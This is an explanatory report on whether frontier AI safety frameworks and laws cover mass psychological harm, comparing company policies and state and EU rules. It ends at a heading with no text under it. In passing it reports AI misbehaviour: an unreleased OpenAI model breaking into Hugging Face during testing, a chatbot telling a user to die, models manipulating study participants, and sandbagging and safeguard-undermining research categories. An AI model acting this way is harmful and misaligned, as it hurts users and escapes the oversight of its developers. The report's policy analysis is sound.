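# Should frontier safety frameworks count mass psychological harm alongside physical catastrophe?

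## What is a frontier safety framework, and what is mass psychological harm?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will find and handle severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" is the industry's word for models at or near the most advanced level. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act with little human control, and companies usually measure the potential harm in deaths or money. Mass psychological harm is emotional or mental suffering among so many people that the total is comparable to a disaster. It might result from a campaign of AI-written harassment within weeks, or from everyday conversations with chatbots over years.

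### Where frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish such a policy, in September of that year, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. OpenAI followed later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a public promise under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to withhold a model altogether if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

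Some governments have since written parts of this into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice helps them comply (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

### How a framework works

Frameworks differ in detail, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a common sequence. Google's staff first name a danger, then identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. Biological weapons are the usual example. A model could help someone who wants to make one and has some scientific training but lacks the expertise.

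The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Google calls this a Critical Capability Level, the minimum a model must be able to do for the path to end in severe harm. For biological weapons, the model would have to give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold therefore measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons.

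Evaluators then test the model. They may ask it questions that biologists helped write, or run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. Google tests a new frontier model before its first general release, and sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the critical level because a model could reach that level between assessments.

If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations for misuse and verify who its users are. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because anyone who stole them could remove the other safeguards.

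In the last step, a governance body inside Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the model to be released. For a model at a critical level, the body needs a safety case, which argues that the safeguards are enough in a form others can assess. The body may also consider how widely the company plans to release the model and whether a rival's model already offers the same help with weaker protection.

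Bengio and colleagues call this kind of rule an if-then commitment, though applying one is less mechanical than the name suggests. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis, and companies typically set no numerical limit on risk, as aviation and nuclear power do. Anthropic has also made its response less automatic. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies do not. It argues that if a careful company paused by itself, the least careful ones might set the pace. GovAI prefers this candour to promises that a company would not keep, but fears that competitors will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

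Including a danger in a framework still matters because the company then tests for it before release, and someone there has grounds to refuse the release. Dangers outside the framework fall under other rules. Anthropic, for example, handles lesser concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal effects. The dispute over psychological harm is therefore largely about which process should handle it. Requiring exact numbers before including it would set a higher standard than companies apply to biological weapons.

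### What counts as psychological harm

Safety engineers have traditionally understood harm as physical damage to people, property and the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue that for AI, engineers should also include psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress. The definition is deliberately broad, covering passing frustration, sadness or anger as well as mental illness that an AI system causes or makes worse. They think a stricter test, such as a medical diagnosis, would fail to reflect how people experience harm from these systems.

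Even under a broad definition of harm, a system that causes some harm can still count as safe. Engineers combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity and then ask whether the risk is acceptable, so they can accept a chatbot that merely irritates its users.

"Mass" refers to the number of people harmed, which can be large even when the rate of harm is small. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. A harm that affected one in ten thousand of those users would reach at least 70,000 people. Whether that amounts to a disaster depends on how badly and how long they suffer.

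Fearnley and colleagues leave out what they call systemic harms, such as discrimination or the decay of democratic institutions. Those harms work slowly through politics, culture and the economy, and testers cannot find them by examining a model's outputs. Psychological harm is easier to study because it happens to a particular person. But part of the objection also applies when the harm is large and slow. If loneliness rises over a decade in which chatbots spread, chatbots will be one influence among many, and a safety test of any single model will do little to explain the rise.

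### Three routes to harm on a mass scale

One route is deliberate misuse against a population. A government, a criminal group or a lone user could use a model to manipulate people, harass them en masse, or flood their screens with traumatic content such as realistic fake footage of atrocities. Of the ways AI could cause widespread suffering, this looks most like the dangers that frameworks already cover, because there is an attacker whom safeguards can hinder.

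Ordinary use of a chatbot can cause harm slowly, without an attacker. Some users may develop emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A chatbot that agrees too readily may reinforce a delusion or go along with a user's thoughts of self-harm. Fearnley and colleagues argue that a commercial motive makes this worse, because a company that designs a system to hold people's attention may do so at the expense of their wellbeing. They also describe a user who asked Google's Gemini chatbot a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents and received a tirade that ended by telling the user to die. Such content may upset a person briefly, but repeated exposure can do much more harm, especially to someone vulnerable.

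Physical disasters also cause distress. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, a danger that frameworks already cover, the bereaved and the survivors would suffer along with the sick. Counting this distress would raise the estimate of the damage and might push some smaller attacks past the threshold for severe harm, but companies would still be watching for the same attacks.

### Why manipulation is only partly a psychological harm

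Several companies' frameworks already mention manipulation, but manipulation overlaps with psychological harm less than one might expect, so these frameworks don't necessarily cover psychological harm.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the listener can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's ability to reason, perhaps by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives the example of two AI models that each discuss a medical decision with someone. One supplies facts that help the person choose well, and the other uses fear to push the person into a choice that damages their health.

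Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's judgement, and occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their own detriment. Neither requires anyone to feel bad. If a chatbot misleads a voter or steers a saver into an unsuitable fund, that person may still be content.

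Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and asked them to consider a public policy question, an investment or a choice between dietary supplements. Some participants discussed it with a model that had a hidden goal, while others read cards with slanted information. The researchers then recorded who had changed their mind, and who would sign a petition, consult an adviser or give up part of a bonus. These outcomes measure influence, and a model could score high on all of them without distressing any participant. The stakes were low because researchers may not inflict real harm on volunteers. The researchers treat the small effects as a possible sign of larger ones, because minor harm to each individual can add up across a society.

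Examples of suffering without manipulation are just as easy to find. Gemini's tirade did not trick anyone. Fearnley and colleagues also discuss Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner.

A threshold for manipulation will cover some psychological harm, mostly where someone misuses a model on purpose. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were among the most frequent manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, and a tactic that works by frightening people may hurt them whether or not it changes their vote. But the threshold will miss the exhausted clinician and may well miss the lonely user who has stopped seeing friends.

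### Acute and gradual harm

Acute harm happens in a single event or a short burst, and people can usually say when it began. Gradual harm builds up over months or years. The difference affects which harms a framework covers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a danger as relevant only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Slow distress from which people recover would fail the last condition, but a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would meet it because death is irreversible.

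Google does have a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory, but it cites the "lower velocity" of the harm as a reason against costly security measures. Slow harm does leave society time to notice and respond, but only if somebody is looking for it. Hospitals would notice a deadly epidemic fairly quickly, whereas a slight rise in depression among chatbot users could continue for years before anyone connected it with the software.

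How quickly psychological harm develops does not depend neatly on how it is caused. Harassers can keep up a campaign for months, and one conversation can push a user into crisis in an evening. Even thousands of acute individual crises might appear in national statistics only as a gradual rise.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally put it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In a standard model from psychological testing, the chance that a system succeeds at a task is

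P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is its ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity the group multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Too little or too much of the tendency leads to failure. The researchers' example is risk aversion, since reckless and timid systems will both choose badly among gambles. Warmth in a chatbot plausibly works the same way, because a cold reply or a clinging one may harm a person in distress. In tests on six model families, the researchers predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

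For weapons, capability is the natural thing to test, because one determined attacker will push a model to its limits, and how it behaves with everyone else doesn't change that risk. A company would learn very little about emotional reliance from a capability test, since almost any fluent chatbot can flatter a lonely user. It needs to measure how often the model does so across millions of conversations.

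Such rates can be measured. In conversations about policy, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of a model's replies when they told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal to pursue. The model was instructed to persuade in both cases, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary chat. These rates also don't measure harm. The first version used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the second, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced.

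The thresholds are still based mainly on capability. The EU's code of practice, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires companies to define their risk tiers by capability and lets them add propensity. Google considers propensities when it judges the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, but its threshold for manipulation depends on what a model can do.

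## Which psychological harms do companies' frameworks count?

Companies' frameworks barely cover psychological harm as a separate risk. Google has a threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025. None of the frameworks compared here has a threshold for emotional reliance or harassment. Several companies address both through other rules. OpenAI also tests its models for emotional reliance before release, but this testing is separate from the process that can stop a release over biological weapons or hacking.

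### OpenAI's persuasion scale

In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. Staff rated a model low, medium, high or critical on each, once without safeguards and once with them.

The persuasion ratings compared a model with human communicators. A model rated low wrote less persuasively than the average person, and one rated medium wrote about as persuasively as a typical article or advertisement. A model rated high had the influence of a very effective politician who could shift opinion across a country. A model rated critical could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Only the critical rating refers to anything like harm to the person persuaded, and that harm need not be distress.

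OpenAI allowed itself to release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower. By April 2025 its recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The next rating up would have blocked their release, but the gap was large. Medium meant a model was about as persuasive as a typical advertisement, and the next rating meant it was about as persuasive as a very effective politician. The medium rating therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was close to having to block a release.

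### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not specify in this definition whether a psychiatric injury can count as grave. The 2023 version used the same economic figure but gave no number for people harmed. OpenAI set the bar high on purpose, so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves smaller harms to its other safety work.

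OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario ends in harm on the scale just defined.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, with those resources or for that cost, using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
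5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measures could remedy it.

OpenAI explained the removal of persuasion in a single paragraph, concluding that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates misuse such as influence operations. It continues to study models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional wellbeing. In its view, many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cites as examples its role in C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

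OpenAI does not say which criteria persuasion fails. It refers in the same sentence to its definition of severe harm, so severity was probably the main obstacle, but it is unclear whether the company also thought persuasion too hard to measure or too slow in its effects. Anyone who wants persuasion back on the list needs to know the reason, because better tests would answer an objection about measurement but not one based on the number of deaths.

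The argument about society is weaker than it looks. An epidemic also calls for a response well beyond one company. OpenAI accepts this, since it would both halt development and contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reached its critical biological threshold, but it still tracks biological risk. Records of where content came from also wouldn't help with every kind of influence. They may expose a fabricated video, but they wouldn't help someone who has grown attached to ChatGPT, because that person already knows it is software.

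OpenAI also applied its criteria less strictly to self-improvement. A model that speeds up AI research does not directly kill anyone, but OpenAI is concerned that abilities might advance faster than its oversight, with consequences it describes as hard to predict. Here it evidently accepts an indirect route to severe harm. Losing oversight would weaken the company's protection against every other danger, which is a reason to treat self-improvement differently. The different treatment still shows that the criteria leave room for judgement.

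OpenAI has a second list, "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. For these it promises to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI did not put persuasion on this list, though it moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

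OpenAI's framework still covers some manipulation as a means to other ends. Its research category for models that can pursue a long series of actions without direction includes successful "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving access or information. A model that tricks an employee into revealing a password could therefore be covered because of the cyberattack that follows. Two other research categories, on models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine their safeguards, cover what models tend to do as well as what they can do. The framework thus already includes models' tendencies, although it does so for behaviour that would defeat OpenAI's own controls.

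In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that several commentators welcomed the clearer risk categories, while some critics criticized the removal of persuasion in particular. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium ratings at the same time, because they had played no part in how it ran the process. Its recent models would therefore have lost their medium rating for persuasion even if OpenAI had kept the category.

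OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed what would deal with persuasion instead: the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave; restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse. These measures are mostly about politics, but some harms have little to do with elections, such as when someone uses a model to frighten an ex-partner or a chatbot encourages a lonely user to withdraw from friends.

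### Mental health at OpenAI since then

Six months later OpenAI added more psychological harms to a different set of tests. It announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its standard safety testing for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania.

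These tests measure propensity, whereas those in the Preparedness Framework mostly measure capability. Evaluators test for emotional reliance by presenting the model with difficult conversations and checking whether each reply meets the company's standards. To test a tracked category, they use a model's most powerful settings and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

The framework and the October 2025 announcement also differ in their consequences. Under the framework, a model that reaches a "High" threshold cannot go on sale until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The announcement sets targets for better behaviour and reports progress,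 but it doesn't give a score below which OpenAI would hold back a model.

In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advertised for a Head of Preparedness. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*, he wrote that 2025 had brought "a preview" of what models might do to people's mental health, and that models were becoming good enough at computer security to find critical vulnerabilities. The job listing described a role responsible for the framework on "new risks of severe harm". That framework covered cybersecurity but not mental health. Altman may have meant to change this, or he may only have been listing the year's difficulties, and a recruitment post is weak evidence of a policy.

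Whether the team still exists is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The next chance to add mental health to the framework came in August 2026, for unrelated reasons. OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). During testing, one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Separately, early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

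OpenAI's own wording was milder. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its monitoring, security measures and work on making models behave as intended. It mentioned neither persuasion nor mental health. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was also working in late September on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should prepare before large training runs. That work, too, is about controlling models during training.

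OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no replacement for the April 2025 text among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. Those posts do include an updated Model Spec and new protections for teenagers, so OpenAI was still changing its rules on how models treat people, but in other documents.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much more a company may do about a danger its framework covers. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical threshold, and said it had delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also planned to limit access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

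The same model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes emotional reliance among six categories of tests for users under 18. The others include self-harm, eating disorders and gore. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI also trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and not to encourage dependency in users of any age. This is real safety work, and it may be more useful than a capability threshold for a harm that depends on a model's everyday behavior. But the public has to trust OpenAI to act on a bad result, whereas for cybersecurity the company wrote down in advance what it would have to do.

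### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its own. It kept that level in version 3.1, of April 2026.

A model reaches this level if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change may happen through a single message or over the course of a person's interactions with the model. Google must also be able to reasonably expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result.

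OpenAI's old scale, by contrast, rated how persuasive a model was, regardless of its use, and its critical level required the ability to persuade almost everyone. Google's definition requires less influence but more harm. A model could meet it by influencing people only in certain situations, if the resulting harm was large enough. That seems closer to how manipulation would cause a disaster, but it makes the threshold harder to test, because evaluators have to estimate the harm as well as the influence.

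Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, which it defines as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. This would include manipulation by a fraudster or a hostile government, but not a company's own chatbot keeping people talking for too long, unless somebody was deliberately using it to cause harm.

Under its framework, Google considers a model acceptable to release if it reaches none of the framework's levels, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning works for weapons but not for emotional reliance, which even an ordinary chatbot can encourage. Google has other safety practices for risks outside the framework. It also says it will keep looking for other areas where severe risks may arise, so it could add emotional reliance to the framework later.

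Google labels its manipulation threshold "exploratory", explaining that research into manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that the threshold may change substantially. A model that reached it would still need safeguards and a safety case before public release.

Google also recommends that developers protect a model at this level against theft with "Security Level 2+", which starts from the second level of a scale by RAND, a research organisation, and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google says it did not go further because the harm is slower and because society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. Yet it recommends the same level for biological weapons and cyberattacks, for different reasons, so its doubts about manipulation have not so far led it to recommend weaker protection. It recommends stronger protection only at the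 thresholds for AI that accelerates or automates AI research.

In practice, this part of the policy matters little for most psychological harm. Securing a model's weights keeps criminals from removing its safeguards, but it doesn't protect people who are being harmed by the official version.

Manipulation does get less attention than some other risks at lower levels of harm. Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower than the critical ones and meant for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human oversight, but none for manipulation or cyberattacks. Much psychological harm would probably fall in this middle range, where a model harms many people without causing a catastrophe. Google says it may add more of these levels as its understanding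 of the risks develops.

### Other developers

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but judged this ability too poorly understood to make commitments about it yet. The policy's thresholds have continued to focus on weapons and highly autonomous AI. Anthropic's separate usage policy bans harassment and manipulation, and its guidance on how Claude should behave discourages unhealthy reliance.

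Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, none of which included manipulation. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's added highly autonomous models, and Amazon's added automated AI research. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its five criteria, and Meta's list is very similar but doesn't require that a risk be measurable. A good test for a danger would therefore not be enough to bring it into Meta's framework, because the harm must still be catastrophic and either immediate or beyond remedy.

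xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a slightly different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It covered malicious use, mainly weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. Under loss of control xAI set a limit on dishonesty: a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A limit of one half is very lax, and lying to a tester is a long way from harming a user. Still, it is a numerical limit on a propensity, in a framework, as a condition of release. A company that wanted to limit how often its chatbot encourages emotional reliance could write the rule in the same form.

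In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer of open models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It lists large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among the risks of misuse. The laboratory uses a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that a model must not cross, and it found that most of the models it tested were past the yellow line for persuasion. Like Google, it treats manipulation as a frontier risk, though both developers are concerned with influence over people more than with their suffering.

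None of these documents sets a threshold for harassment. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta treat it as misconduct by a customer and forbid it in their rules for users. They can close the customer's account, but they have not committed to measuring, before release, how much a new model would help someone harass thousands of people at once.

The table covers the version of each framework discussed above. A company marked "Not in framework" may or may not have a product rule on the subject.

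| Developer and version | Manipulation | Emotional reliance | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Other policies; in the framework until April 2025 | Other policies, with tests before release | Other policies |
| Google, 2026 | In framework, exploratory | Not in framework | Other policies |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Other policies | Other policies | Other policies |
| Meta, 2025 | Not in framework | Not in framework | Other policies |
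| xAI, 2025 | Not in framework, apart from a limit on dishonesty | Not in framework | Not in framework |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Not in framework | Not in framework | Not in framework |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not in framework | Not in framework | Not in framework |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | In framework | Not in framework | Not in framework |

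## How do laws, government bodies and harm taxonomies treat non-physical harm?

American laws on frontier AI are about as narrow as the companies' own frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and all three define the danger by deaths, serious injuries and property damage. European law is broader, and its accompanying code of practice requires signatories to assess manipulation. Elsewhere, legislators have mostly handled psychological harm through rules for particular products, such as social media and companion chatbots. Unlike the frontier laws, some of these rules protect a single distressed user, but they seldom affect whether a company may release a model.

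### Three states, one definition

The frameworks that California's Senate Bill 53 has required since January 2026 must deal with "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that phrase decides what they have to cover. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive's copy, requires a foreseeable and material risk that the company's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on a certain scale. That scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

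- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute.

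New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to match. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), has the same numbers, single-incident rule and three kinds of conduct, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. That law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but large developers will not need a published framework under it until January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to the other two. It argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state.

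Congress may write that standard into federal law. In July 2026 two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed a bill to replace differing state rules with national ones, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the single-incident requirement, and adds cyber weapons to the list. The bill has moved slowly, and none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

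### Could a psychological injury qualify?

None of the three state laws defines "serious injury". Other clauses of SB 53 refer to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that California's legislators left "injury" unqualified here on purpose, and that severe psychiatric illness counts. The other side could point to the law's opening findings, which list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers that prompted it.

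Accepting psychiatric illness as serious injury would bring few cases of mass psychological harm within the definition. Suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, blackmails several hundred teenagers with fake intimate pictures, and more than 50 of them become seriously ill. Extortion is one of the listed crimes, so the case would meet the definition if a court accepted their illness as serious injury and treated the whole campaign as one incident. If a person directed the same campaign, there would be meaningful human oversight and the case would probably fall outside the definition. A chatbot that reinforced delusions in thousands of users would probably fall outside it too, because it would have committed none of the listed crimes and thousands of separate conversations are hardly a single incident. Even sixty suicides over a year of such conversations would be difficult to include.

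The single-incident rule and the list of conduct therefore exclude far more psychological harm than the word "injury" does. If legislators only inserted "or psychological" before "injury", the change would cover little beyond a few cases of automated extortion.

The same definition limits what developers must report to the states. They must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk; death or bodily injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of the model; and certain cases where a model deceives its developer. A company that noticed a cluster of mental breakdowns among its users would have no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

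California's built-in review is unlikely to change this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those updates could change which companies the law covers, but not which harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows a broader review, in which the state's emergency management agency may recommend any change to the law in a yearly report, starting in January 2029.

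Companies can put more in their frameworks than the law requires, but SB 53 may discourage them from doing so. It requires companies to follow their frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. Because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, it is unclear whether a voluntary promise about emotional reliance would also become enforceable. A cautious company might prefer to make that promise in another document.

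### Utah's two-part bill

Utah came closest of these states to putting both kinds of harm in one frontier law. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (HB 286, 2026) defined a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a "child safety risk". The definition of catastrophic risk was much like California's but specified serious *bodily* injury, which rules out the argument that psychiatric illness counts. A child safety risk was the risk that a chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or "severe emotional distress".

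That wording avoids the question of whether software can intend anything. It also draws on an idea already established in American courts, where people can sue one another for inflicting severe emotional distress. Because it sets no minimum number of victims, it would cover harm to a single child.

The bill treated the two risks differently. For catastrophic risk, a large developer had to define thresholds and review its assessments when deciding whether to release a model. For child safety, it had to assess and reduce the risk, respond to incidents and publish summaries before putting a new model into a chatbot, but the bill required neither thresholds nor a review tied to the release decision. The child safety rules covered only chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users, and the bill did not cover distress in adults.

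HB 286 failed in March 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. The administration wanted to regulate AI federally and objected to a patchwork of state laws, so the defeat is poor evidence that the bill failed because it covered emotional distress. Like HB 286, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly paired catastrophic risk with child safety, but it defined a child safety incident as death or bodily injury. Connecticut adopted SB 5, which regulates frontier developers and includes rules on chatbots and youth safety, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

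### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths. Under Article 3, the risk must be tied to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on them. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A recital near the start of the Act adds that harm from AI can be "physical, psychological, societal or economic". Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the rest of the Act.

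A wave of depression or psychosis could clearly be damage to public health. But a systemic risk must also be *specific* to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and this condition is harder to meet. A developer could object that people grow attached to quite modest chatbots, so emotional reliance is not specific to frontier models. A regulator might answer that longer memory, a realistic voice and greater persuasiveness strengthen the attachment, but would need evidence for it.

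The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out procedures for applying the definition. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Code's appendix includes public mental health among its examples of these further risks.

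The manipulation route is much stronger than the mental health route, because a signatory must cover manipulation but assesses mental health in depth only if it decides that its model poses a systemic risk there. But the Code describes manipulation chiefly as the distortion of beliefs and behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, so a signatory could assess it thoroughly without examining whether anyone suffered.

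Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk by either route, it must take the risk through much the same steps as in a frontier framework and then decide whether to go ahead with developing or selling the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Psychological harm lacks this kind of pre-release check almost everywhere else. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, so it has committed to assess manipulation in Europe, although it had removed persuasion from its own framework a few months earlier.

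The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that the safety chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems. This limits its coverage of companion chatbots, because much of what makes them hard to leave, such as their personas, notifications and repeated questions, is part of the product rather than the model.

### Manipulation bans and incident reports

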